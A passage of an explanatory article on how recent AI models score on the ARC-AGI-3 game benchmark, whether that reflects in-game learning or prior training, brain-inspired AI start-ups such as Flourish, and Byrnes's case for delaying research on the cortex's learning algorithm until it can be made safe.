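| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Its reasoning, with older material in condensed form | 99.9% |

The 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the highest score reported at the March release by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. These games cover a small part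 of that range.

The best model keeps changing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. The index combines many different tests, so it is a weaker measure than ARC-AGI-3 of how a model deals with something new.

### Did the models learn during the games or before them?

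A model's weights do not change while it plays, so anything it learns during a game has to be in the text or other temporary information it retains. Researchers can test how much that information matters by changing what the model can keep. With the same trained model, Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% when it could keep only notes and 98.6% when it could also keep its reasoning. At a medium setting, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. Some of the retained material may have been unfinished plans rather than discoveries about the game, so learning may not account for the whole difference.

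The earlier results for GPT-5.6 Sol support the same conclusion but are harder to compare. OpenAI says that changing two settings tripled the score, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not come from the same games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, but not software built specifically for the test. An earlier experiment shows why he makes this distinction. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-written software and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the first score reflected what the programmers knew.

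Knowledge gained in a game can also be passed on. In Agno's *ARC AGI Arcade*, a small Google model scored 37 on its own and 96 after receiving notes from a stronger model that had already played. This suggests that discovering how the games work is harder than using that knowledge. Agno sells software for AI agents and ran the test itself on public games, so the result needs independent confirmation.

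Training before the test matters too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar games, though Anthropic has not said so. When Guanghan Ning tested the model on a private set of interactive puzzles, its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, so it must have recognised a pattern it already knew rather than learned the rules by playing. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

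Earlier models had also relied on stored knowledge, but less successfully. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they sometimes mistook a new game for one from their training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The scores therefore reflect both training and learning within the game, in proportions that nobody has measured. Researchers could estimate the proportions by inventing games with new kinds of rules and testing models trained before and after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, each with and without a record of its earlier moves. But a model's ability to learn within a game also comes from training, as it did for Harlow's monkeys. Chollet's formula counts all that training as experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game. Astra's result is good evidence that a language model can acquire a fast way of learning new games, but not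 that the algorithm that trained Astra is as efficient as a child's brain. ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out the human players' decades of experience, so the comparison doesn't measure the brain's algorithm either.

### Attempts to copy the cortex

Some companies are betting that AI developers can still learn from the brain. Thomas Reardon, who created Internet Explorer and later led work at Meta on a wristband for controlling devices, has founded a start-up called Flourish. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes its aim as energy-efficient AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported in June that the company had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos.

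The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Flourish blames AI's much greater energy use on how engineers structure the models, rather than on the chips. Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. The gap can be much larger for training. A brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours by the age of 18, whereas a training run that drew 10 megawatts for 90 days would use 21,600 megawatt-hours, or nearly 7,000 times as much. But the trained model can then serve millions of people, while each child has to learn separately.

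A design can be energy-efficient without containing the cortex's learning algorithm. Brains save energy partly by keeping most neurons quiet most of the time, and an engineer could copy that while training the network in the usual way. Flourish has persuaded wealthy backers to invest heavily, but that is weak evidence that its idea will work. A system that learned many different skills from about as much experience as a child gets would be better evidence.

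The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is trying to copy the cortex more directly. Its software, Monty, consists of repeated modules based on cortical columns and learns to recognise household objects by moving a sensor over them. This is a long way from language or science, so for now Monty fits Byrnes's description of cortical simulations as toy models.

### Should this work wait?

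Byrnes hopes that researchers will keep failing to discover the cortex's algorithm until they know how to make machines that use it safe. His concern follows from his guesses about computing power and research time. If one graphics card provides enough computing power, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method is known, and governments could not control it by watching a few large data centres. If a promising prototype is only a few person-years of work away from a machine that outperforms people, researchers would have little time to study the dangers after the first impressive results. He expects that, by default, the machine would have drives unlike anything in human nature.

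He is pessimistic about achieving a delay. Most campaigns against AGI focus on large language models, and researchers looking for alternatives can present their work as the safer option. He also thinks it would be almost impossible to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish their results.

The case for delay would be much weaker if language models reached AGI first, or if a brain-like system needed as much computing power and research as they do. Discouraging research on the cortex would then add little safety, and it would slow work that might reduce AI's energy use or help people with brain disorders. If Byrnes is right, even a few extra years could be valuable. His estimates are uncertain, but the possibility is worth preparing for even if they aren't exactly right.

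Given this division of the brain, researchers could compromise by holding back on the cortex's learning algorithm and studying how hardwired circuits produce social motives. Byrnes would welcome this, because it might show how to give a machine a drive for something like kindness before anyone can build the rest of the machine. Marblestone suggests comparing these circuits in related species with different social instincts. He thinks the same research might help explain addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, which may involve faults in the brain's internal training signals. Testing the theory properly would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

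The two kinds of research may be hard to keep apart. If Marblestone is right that training signals are what AI researchers understand least, discovering the brain's signals could make machines more capable as well as safer. Studying the circuits for curiosity and attention carries the most obvious risk, since Byrnes considers those drives necessary for general intelligence. Studying the circuits for sympathy or guilt seems less likely to speed up AI, though an interest in other people could help a machine learn from them. Marblestone warns that what steers a human brain may fail to steer a machine far more intelligent than a person, so even a complete understanding of the social circuits might not be enough to make such a machine safe.
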